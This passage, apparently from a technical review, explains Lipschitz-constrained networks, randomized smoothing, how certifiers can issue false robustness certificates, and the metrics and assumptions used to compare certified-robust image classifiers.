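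W is a reflection. It reverses the part of the input that lies along V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. If V were square, W would equal −I whatever V contained. A single layer of this kind cannot rotate its input by 45 degrees, because W is always symmetric. But two reflections can make a rotation, and Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of these layers do about as well as networks built from less restricted ones.

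Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position. Making that grid orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. In their network, BRONet, Lai and colleagues therefore apply a Fourier transform to the image and the weights. A convolution that wraps around the image's edges then becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. They apply the formula to each matrix and transform the result back.

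Other layers produce orthogonal matrices from skew-symmetric ones, using the Cayley transform or, in SOC layers, the matrix exponential. AOL layers rescale the weights so that their norm is at most 1, while CPL, SLL and Sandwich layers build the activation function into the construction. Parseval networks only penalise the difference between WᵀW and I, so their layers are approximately orthogonal.

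In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) leave out the conversion from V to W. They start with an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each training step, so it stays orthogonal. Instead of using convolutions, their network passes information between neighbouring pixels by shifting some of the features one position up, down, left or right. They prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with or without a change of sign.

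The ReLU activation function is 1-Lipschitz, but it erases differences between negative values by mapping them all to 0. For example, it turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3). Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts each pair of numbers in descending order and so turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1). LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the features and leaves the others unchanged.

### Rewarding the margin

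A network that gives every class almost the same score can easily be 1-Lipschitz, but its certified radii are close to zero. For a network with constant L to certify a radius of ε, the margin has to exceed √2·L·ε. The hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

loss = max(0, √2·L·ε − margin)

During training, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative when the network misclassifies the input. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255 (about 0.141), the target margin is 0.2. A photograph with a margin of 0.05 adds its shortfall of 0.15 to the loss, and one with a margin of 0.3 adds nothing.

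Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. It has no target margin, but subtracting an offset from the correct class's score before softmax has a similar effect, because the loss is then low only if that score exceeds the others by more than the offset. Dividing all scores by a high temperature also has a similar effect, because the probabilities stay well below 1 and larger margins continue to reduce the loss. Brau and colleagues note that this raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers ordinary accuracy.

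GloRo, a method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an extra class that means "abstain". Its score is

abstain = runner-up's score + √2·L·ε

If the scores for "cat", "dog" and "horse" are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2 and L is 1, then for ε = 0.141 the abstain class scores 0.9. "Cat" still has the highest score, so the label is certified. For ε = 0.25, the abstain class has the highest score, 1.05, because the margin of 0.3 is too small for that radius. Training uses plain cross-entropy on all four classes. It can lower the loss by widening the margin or by reducing L, which GloRo re-estimates as the weights change.

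Later losses control the margin more finely. EMMA gives each rival class its own offset. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss shrinks the contribution of images that already have a large margin, so training concentrates on the others. In their comparison, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy and 0.284 with logit annealing.

### Training with local bounds

All these networks control the global Lipschitz constant, but a certificate needs a bound only near the image. A local bound can be smaller because it leaves out hidden units whose output is constant throughout the ball. An ordinary ReLU is constant only when its input is negative. Huang and colleagues gave each ReLU a trainable ceiling, above which its output is also constant (*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, 2021). According to Han and Kim, this tightens the local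 bound and improves certified robustness (*Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, 2025).

Han and Kim take a network already trained on attacks, replace some of its ReLUs with linear functions, and continue training. They replace unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative within the ball. Bound-propagation methods have to allow for both cases with a ReLU, but not with a linear function. Han and Kim choose the units with the widest input ranges and the largest outgoing weights, since these loosen the bound most.

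The tests used ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST. The replacement reduced the local Lipschitz constant to about the level of networks trained specifically for certification.

Replacing an unstable ReLU with a line of slope 1 or less can raise the local constant, although their explanation states that it never does. In the earlier example, the lead 2 − max(0, t) + max(0, −t − 0.5) has a constant of 1 because its two units are never on together. If the line t replaces the first ReLU, the lead has a slope of −2 below t = −0.5, and the constant doubles. A calculated bound that treats the units as independent is 2 both before and after the change. Their statement does hold for bounds of this kind if the line's slope is between 0 and 1, so the method's benefit may come partly from making the network easier to analyse.

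Han and Kim also add a loss that is meant to push unstable units towards being always on or always off. The printed formula is 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), where s is the slope of a unit's upper limit. This slope is near 1 if the unit is almost always on and near 0 if it is almost always off. The loss is lowest at s = 0 and highest at s = 1, so as printed it only favours switching units off.

### Current certified accuracies

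BRONet and LipNeXt appear to hold the current records for Lipschitz networks. The first table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii, with pixel values between 0 and 1. "Clean accuracy" is accuracy on unaltered photographs. Some of the networks were also trained on artificially generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
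|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

An older AOL network does better than the first two at 108/255, with 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

The ImageNet results include LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

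| Network | Parameters | Generated images | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 3 percentage points over earlier work at the smaller radius. Their improvement over the BRONet that used generated images is only 0.5 points, and their network is about 23 times as large. The improvement at radius 1 is much clearer.

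These radii are small. A change of ℓ2 size 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, shifts each colour value by about two-thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale. Spread over an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change shifts each value by less than a tenth of a step.

On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy of 92.7% is close to the 92.95% that Singh and Pakrashi measured for the smallest MobileNetV3, though larger unconstrained networks do better. The gap is much wider on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters labels roughly 76% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 57% for a LipNeXt network about 80 times its size.

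### Why certified networks are less accurate

Rescaling a network's scores can lower its Lipschitz constant to 1 without changing any label, so the lower accuracy of these networks must come from how they are built and trained.

One cause of the lower accuracy is the demand for margin. The two LipNeXt networks in the ImageNet table are the same size, but the one trained for radius 1 has a clean accuracy 16 points lower. Chiron and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the Lipschitz constant and kept the loss fixed. A network limited to a constant of 1 was much less accurate than one with a constant of 32. They argue that where the correct label changes over a short distance, a network with a low constant cannot change its probabilities fast enough and must spread them over several classes. This explains low confidence better than wrong labels, since the correct class needs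 only a small lead to be predicted.

Lai and colleagues blame limited capacity, meaning that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent too few functions. They prove that, with high probability,

average margin loss in training ≥ error rate − 2 × complexity − a small term

The margin loss is between 0 and 1 and is positive for any image whose margin is below a target τ. The complexity measures how well networks of this kind could fit random labels, and it is at most L/τ times the average ℓ2 length of an input. A small L therefore limits how far the training loss can fall below the error rate.

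But the theorem does not show that the error rate has to be high, and its bound is too loose to be informative. A CIFAR-10 photograph of medium brightness has a length of about 28, so for L = 1 and τ = 0.2 the limit on the complexity is about 140. The theorem then implies only that the loss is above a large negative number.

Experiments are stronger evidence for the capacity explanation than the theorem is. When Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 features on 400 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 helped less, raising certified accuracy from 26.2% to 26.8%.

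A shortage of training data also limits certified accuracy. Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting on a small training set. Adding four million generated images to the training data raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by almost 8 percentage points.

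Brau and colleagues cite an estimate by Prach and Lampert (2025) that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. The generated images make the set about 80 times larger, which is more than six doublings, so at that rate they should have added about 30 points. Either generated images help much less than real ones, or the benefit levels off as the set grows.

### Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz guarantee

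Randomized smoothing puts no restrictions on the network's layers. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs an ordinary classifier on the copies, and outputs the most common label. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for ℓ2 guarantees. Brau and colleagues explain that the two are closely related.

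Let p_c(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the label c. Smoothing turns into a Lipschitz method if we use the score

G_c(x) = Φ⁻¹(p_c(x))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and 0.99 gives about 2.33. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of G_c is at most 1/σ for any original classifier.

A classifier with a flat decision boundary shows where 1/σ comes from. If an input x is at distance a from the boundary, on the side labelled c, a noisy copy gets another label only if the noise towards the boundary exceeds a. So p_c is Φ(a/σ), and G_c is a/σ. Moving x towards the boundary by r lowers G_c by r/σ. By a standard result about Gaussian noise, no other region that starts with the same probability can lose more of it from a move of length r.

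Let A be the most likely label and B the runner-up. After a move of size r, G_A has fallen by at most r/σ and G_B has risen by at most r/σ. The lead therefore has a constant of 2/σ, and the label cannot change within

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this radius in 2019. In the toy network at t = 0 with σ = 0.5, a noisy copy gets the label A if the noise is below 1.25. Then p_A is Φ(2.5), or about 0.994, and the formula gives 0.25 × (2.5 + 2.5) = 1.25. This equals the true radius because the toy network has a single boundary. The global constant of the scores guarantees a radius of only 0.5. Smoothing uses only the labels, so steep scores don't reduce the radius it guarantees.

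Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a real network, so it has to be estimated from a sample. If the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat", then with 99.9% confidence p_A is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. The runner-up's probability is then at most about 0.007, and the guaranteed radius is about 2.46σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius would be 3.81σ. In up to one case in a thousand, the lower bound on p_A is too high, and the certificate may then be false.

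Hu and colleagues consider even this failure rate unacceptable for security-critical uses and object that reducing it takes many more samples. But if the votes are unanimous, only twice as many copies are needed to get the same radius with a failure rate of one in a million. A more serious problem is that, even without this increase, smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image, so most studies have tested at most 1,000 images. Anyone who relies on the guarantee also has to use the vote for every prediction.

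### Guarantees that fail in code

The proof behind a Lipschitz certificate requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but many programs estimate each layer's norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix, and measures how much W stretches the result. Gram iteration instead repeatedly squares WᵀW and uses all the entries of the result to calculate an upper bound that approaches the norm from above. The table compares the two methods for a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 2, so its norm is 3. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

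| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

Stopping power iteration after one step makes the radius about 5% too large. If the same error occurred in each of 20 layers, the radius would be 2.6 times its correct value.

Layers designed to be orthogonal may also fail to be exactly so. Lai and colleagues note that SOC truncates an infinite series and that another construction, LOT, uses an iteration that can break down, so either may produce a layer that stretches distances. LipNeXt also truncates a series, though it restores exact orthogonality once per pass through the training data. It trains in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If each of 32 layers stretched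 distances by 1%, the network's constant could be as high as 1.37.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make GloRo's published code issue false certificates:

- The code miscalculated the Lipschitz constant of layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which hardly affects the true constant. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.
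- It certified any input on which all the scores are equal, at any radius. The true radius of a tie is zero, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs.
- For extremely small weights, rounding reduced the calculated constant to 0, which makes every radius look safe.

The first two were programming errors, which they reported to the developers. The third comes from the computer's arithmetic.

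Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about code. The certifier uses Gram iteration to calculate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each class's lead over every other class. For each prediction, it checks that the predicted class's lead over every other class is larger than the corresponding bound times the radius. Dafny verifies that the program certifies only predictions that meet the definition of robustness. The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own rounding cannot cause an error.

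The definition still assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks round at every step. Rounding makes the output jump, as in Goodfellow's staircase, so a network running on a computer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from the verified program for all three networks tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

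An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But the standard 32-bit format can store numbers near one million only in steps of 1/16, so rounding removes most of the detail in the hidden units' values.

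The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network labelled differently. The same attack produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certificates issued for CIFAR-10. The search may have missed other false certificates.

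Increasing the Lipschitz constant would not fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and requires the margin to exceed the constant times the radius by more than an upper bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. The new check rejects every certificate that the attacks had shown to be false and takes milliseconds per input. It lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements in a more precise number format recover most of the loss.

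Murray's certifier handles only dense networks with ReLUs, so it does not cover BRONet or LipNeXt. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind it, but the certificates come from a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

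## From single inputs to a whole classifier

A certified radius belongs to one input, so a test set of 10,000 images produces 10,000 radii. Comparing two classifiers means boiling these down to a few numbers, and the choice of summary can decide which classifier looks better. Suppose that two networks label the same five images correctly, with these certified radii:

| | Radii | Average | Certified at 0.05 | At 0.25 | At 1 |
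|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2.0 | 0.48 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Second network | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first network has the larger average, but the second is far better for anyone who expects changes of size 0.25.

### Certified accuracy and its curve

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are correctly labelled and certified to at least a given radius. A wrong label counts as a failure, however stable it is. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that an abstention also counts as a failure.

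A useless classifier can have high certified accuracy if one class dominates the test set. If 95% of the connections in a network log are legitimate, a classifier that labels every connection "legitimate" has a certified accuracy of 95% at every radius. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a classifier that always predicts the same class has a certified accuracy of only 10%.

Brau and colleagues distinguish certified accuracy from robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose true safe radius is large enough. Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy under an attack, which is an upper bound.

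Many papers report these figures at a single radius. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the result for every radius instead. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that 12 of the 22 adversarial robustness papers they examined from three leading conferences used only one radius. To show why this matters, they attacked five CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ changes of three sizes. The table gives the share of test photographs on which each network failed.

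| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training (AT) | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Training with a robust loss (KW) | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Large-margin training with AT | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Large-margin training for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, ranks first at radius 1/255 but last among the four robust methods at 8/255. Testing at a few more radii does not fully solve the problem that rankings depend on the radius. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two lists of radii with none in common, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every radius on one list and the second is more robust at every radius on the other.

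A full curve can also show that a network fits its training radius too closely. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the curves for networks trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 changed slope near that radius. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the radius at which robustness would be tested.

### The average certified radius

The average certified radius is the mean radius over the whole test set, with misclassified inputs counted as 0. It equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve. For the first network in the opening example, certified accuracy is 100% up to a radius of 0.1 and 20% from there to 2.0, so the area is 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.48. Because the measure is a mean, one image with a huge radius can offset many with tiny ones.

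Research on randomized smoothing has relied heavily on this average. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten papers that customised a network and claimed a new record. Seven of them based the claim on the average, though they did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun and colleagues' simplest counterexample is a classifier that always gives the same label. Suppose that there are two equally common classes and that the noise level σ is 1. The constant classifier is right on half the inputs. A second classifier is right on every input and gives the correct label to 90% of its noisy copies. Their average certified radii depend on how many noisy copies one draws:

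| Copies per input | Constant classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The two classifiers switch order twice, although neither has changed. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores about 1.9 and the other about 1.3. The same problem arises without smoothing, because a constant classifier's true safe radius is infinite. Averaging exact radii would make it look infinitely robust, even though its certified accuracy never exceeds 50%.

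The average also weights improvements very unevenly. In smoothing, the radius depends on p_A, the probability that a noisy copy gets the most likely label. Raising p_A for a correctly labelled image from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. If the correct label's probability is below 0.5, a small increase adds nothing.

To check whether this bias could explain the published records, Sun and colleagues deliberately neglected hard images when training networks. After a warm-up period, they discarded training images with a low p_A and trained more often on the remaining images with a larger radius. They also searched for noise of a fixed length that would make the network misclassify the image. This recipe gave the highest average on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tried. The table compares its results for σ = 0.5 with those of plain training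 on noisy images and of CAT-RS, the previous best method.

| Method | Average radius | Certified at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Compared with plain noise, the new recipe raises the average by 35% but loses the correct label on more than 9% of the test images. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real. Neglecting hard images explains only part of the losses. When they used each part of the recipe separately at σ = 0.25, discarding images lowered accuracy at radius 0 by 0.1 percentage points, while the noise search lowered it by 4.6. At σ = 1, each lowered it by more than 4 points.

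They recommend replacing the average with either the best certified accuracy at each radius or the distribution of p_A. For a fixed σ, the radius depends only on p_A, so this distribution holds much the same information as the certified-accuracy curve, but it also allows comparisons across different numbers of noisy copies.

Nobody seems to have published a defence of the average, but researchers still use it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how drawing fewer copies lowers both the average and certified accuracy.

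### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether the supposed conflict between accuracy and robustness arises because images of different classes lie too close together. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest of these ℓ∞ distances.

| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual attack radius |
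|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in Restricted ImageNet and SVHN. If two images are more than twice the attack radius apart, the balls around them do not overlap, so a classifier can give each ball a different label. Every pair in all four datasets is this far apart.

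Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Let 2r be the smallest distance between two classes, and give each class i the score

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

The classifier picks the class with the *lowest* score. An image's own class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the image by up to r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than the right one. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106. After an attack of size 0.031, a training image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. The scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so this classifier is smooth as well as accurate. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods and is not inherent in the task.

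The measured distances are upper limits on the true gaps, because adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Using 10,000 images per dataset, Risse and colleagues found smallest distances of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10, both larger than Yang and colleagues' figures for the training sets. Yang and colleagues accept that closer pairs may exist but expect them to be rare.

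In some datasets, the classes are much closer together. Risse and colleagues found images of two different signs only 0.07 apart in a set of German traffic signs. Accuracy and robustness start to conflict at half the distance between classes, where the two balls meet, although Risse and colleagues put that point at the full distance. For the traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, barely above the commonly used radius of 8/255 (about 0.031).

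The proof also assumes that the classifier is built with access to every image in each class, and it does not account for altered images that people would label differently from the originals. For MNIST, r is about 0.37, so the ideal classifier would give the original label to many of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by only 0.3, even though people read them as different digits.

The existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that it can be learned from data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues this with a theorem about a family of classification problems. Every problem in the family has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple learning algorithm always finds a classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy, but this does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn the robust one.

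Yang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on about 93% of the training photographs but only 44% of the test photographs. Later results suggest that more data and larger networks can close much of this gap. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network withstood a stronger attack on almost three-quarters of the test photographs. It was also about as accurate on unaltered photographs as Yang and colleagues' ordinary network.

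### Local Lipschitz values and robust accuracy

Yang and colleagues also measured whether smoother networks resist attacks better. For each test image, they searched the ball for the input that gave the largest ratio

(ℓ1 change in the scores) / (ℓ∞ distance from the image)

and averaged these ratios over the test set. The ratio compares the centre with one other input, so it is an estimate of Q for the whole list of scores. Because the search took only ten steps, the true values may be higher. A ten-step attack measured robust accuracy, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

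The table shows six of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes during training. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on an attacked copy of it, and β is the weight of this penalty.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Local Lipschitz value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
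| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

Across all ten networks, the rank correlation between smoothness and accuracy under attack is about 0.68. Most of this correlation reflects the difference between networks trained to resist attacks and the rest. Among the seven networks trained with AT, TRADES or a related method called robust self-training, the correlation is only about 0.1.

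Gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same Lipschitz value, but TRADES has twice the accuracy under attack. The safe radius also depends on the margin, which the table leaves out. On MNIST, raising β from 3 to 6 in the smaller of two networks cut the Lipschitz value from 7.8 to 2.9, but accuracy under attack fell from 96.7% to 93.7%.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, helped in several cases. For TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, it raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and halved the Lipschitz value. On CIFAR-10, however, the Lipschitz values for adversarial training and robust self-training rose with dropout, although Yang and colleagues write that it made the networks smoother for all methods.

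### From radii to a failure rate

Certified accuracy gives every test image the same weight, but a system in use meets some inputs much more often than others. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input it receives. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

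failure probability = Σ Op_i · λ_i

Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell. The values of Op_i make up the operational profile, which describes how people will use the system.

Suppose three cells occur 70%, 25% and 5% of the time and have error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The failure probability is 1.3%, and the rarest cell contributes most of it. If that cell's share rises to 20% and the first cell's falls to 55%, the failure probability more than triples, to 4.3%, although the classifier is the same.

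Zhao and colleagues' worked case comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a unit square with two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two points with different labels, which is 0.004013. Cut the square into 250 by 250 cells with sides of 0.004, so that no cell contains data points with different labels.
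2. Estimate how often each cell occurs by smoothing the data points into a continuous density.
3. Give each cell the label of the data points in it. If a cell is empty, use the label that the classifier most often gives to random inputs there.
4. Run the classifier on random inputs from each cell and count the wrong answers.

The average error rate over all the cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by how often inputs fell in them raised it to 0.49%, because the classifier's mistakes were concentrated near the middle of the square, where inputs were common.

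Zhao and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence, but this does not follow from their formula and the variance they print. The formula uses the square root of the variance, so the printed variance of 0.000004 would give a limit of about 0.88%. The reported limit is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Even 0.88% is less than half the classifier's ordinary test error of 1.80%. Chance may explain part of the difference, but step 3 can also hide mistakes. If the classifier mislabels an entire empty cell, its wrong answer becomes the "true" label and the cell's estimated error rate is zero. Many of the 62,500 cells may well be empty.

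The method rests on six assumptions:

- The estimates for different cells are independent.
- The classes are separated, and the available data reveal by how much.
- The data represent future use.
- All inputs in a small enough cell have the same true label.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
- All inputs within a cell are equally likely.

Zhao and colleagues concede that the first assumption is hard to justify and that the third often fails because developers collect balanced training data. Developers could instead estimate the profile from unlabelled records of actual use. For the second assumption, Zhao and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues as showing that r is three to seven times the usual attack radius. But those multiples are for the full distance between classes, which is 2r. For SVHN, r is only about 1.5 times the attack radius.

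Images have far too many cells to check, since dividing each pixel's range into ten slices would give MNIST 10^784 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divided the compressed space into cells, and tested only the most common ones. They estimated failure probabilities of 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 2.35% and 8.53%, but gave no confidence limits.

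A certified radius can replace random sampling within a cell. If a proof shows that the classifier gives the correct label on a share v of the cell's volume, then λ_i is at most 1 − v. Zhao and colleagues print v instead of 1 − v, which would imply certain failure in a fully proved cell. In the unit square, an ℓ∞ ball that reaches 90% of the way from a cell's centre to its sides covers 0.9², or 81%, of the cell, so λ_i is at most 19%. In high dimensions, however, a radius helps only if its ball covers the whole cell. With 784 pixels, a ball that reaches 90% of the way covers 0.9^784, or about 10^−36, of the cell, so the upper bound on λ_i is practically 100%.

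Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method to underwater and ground robots. They prefer error probabilities to worst-case radii because a classifier fails a worst-case test if it has a single adversarial example, however rare, while every practical application accepts some risk. This preference is reasonable for sensor noise or a change of light, which rarely pushes an input in the worst direction. An attacker searches for that direction, so the assumption that all inputs in a cell are equally likely no longer holds.

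### Beyond the test set

A test set is a sample, so even exact radii leave some uncertainty about how the classifier will do on new inputs. If the certified accuracy is 70% on 1,000 images, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is larger than many differences between published methods. That margin applies only to new images from the same source. A different camera or a snowy road may produce inputs with much smaller radii. One can certify each new input as it arrives, but this shows only that the predicted label is stable, not that it is correct.

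A single figure can also hide complete failure on one class. If one kind of road sign makes up 1% of the test set, a classifier can get every example of that sign wrong and lose only one percentage point of certified accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest checking accuracy separately for each class. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high average radius but never learns certain faces.

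The guarantee may not cover the changes that matter in practice. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, the certified ℓ2 radii are 0.05 and 0.15, but the expected attacker can change each relevant traffic feature by up to 0.05. Together, those changes can have an ℓ2 size of about 0.19 to 0.26, and the paper acknowledges that its radii do not fully cover them.

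Averaging the safe radius over only the correctly labelled inputs can make a less accurate classifier look more robust. Suppose one classifier is right on 90% of the test set, with an average radius of 0.3 on those inputs, and another is right on 60%, with an average of 0.4. If each mislabelled input counts as radius 0, because it needs no attack to be misclassified, the averages over the whole test set are 0.27 and 0.24, and the first classifier ranks higher.
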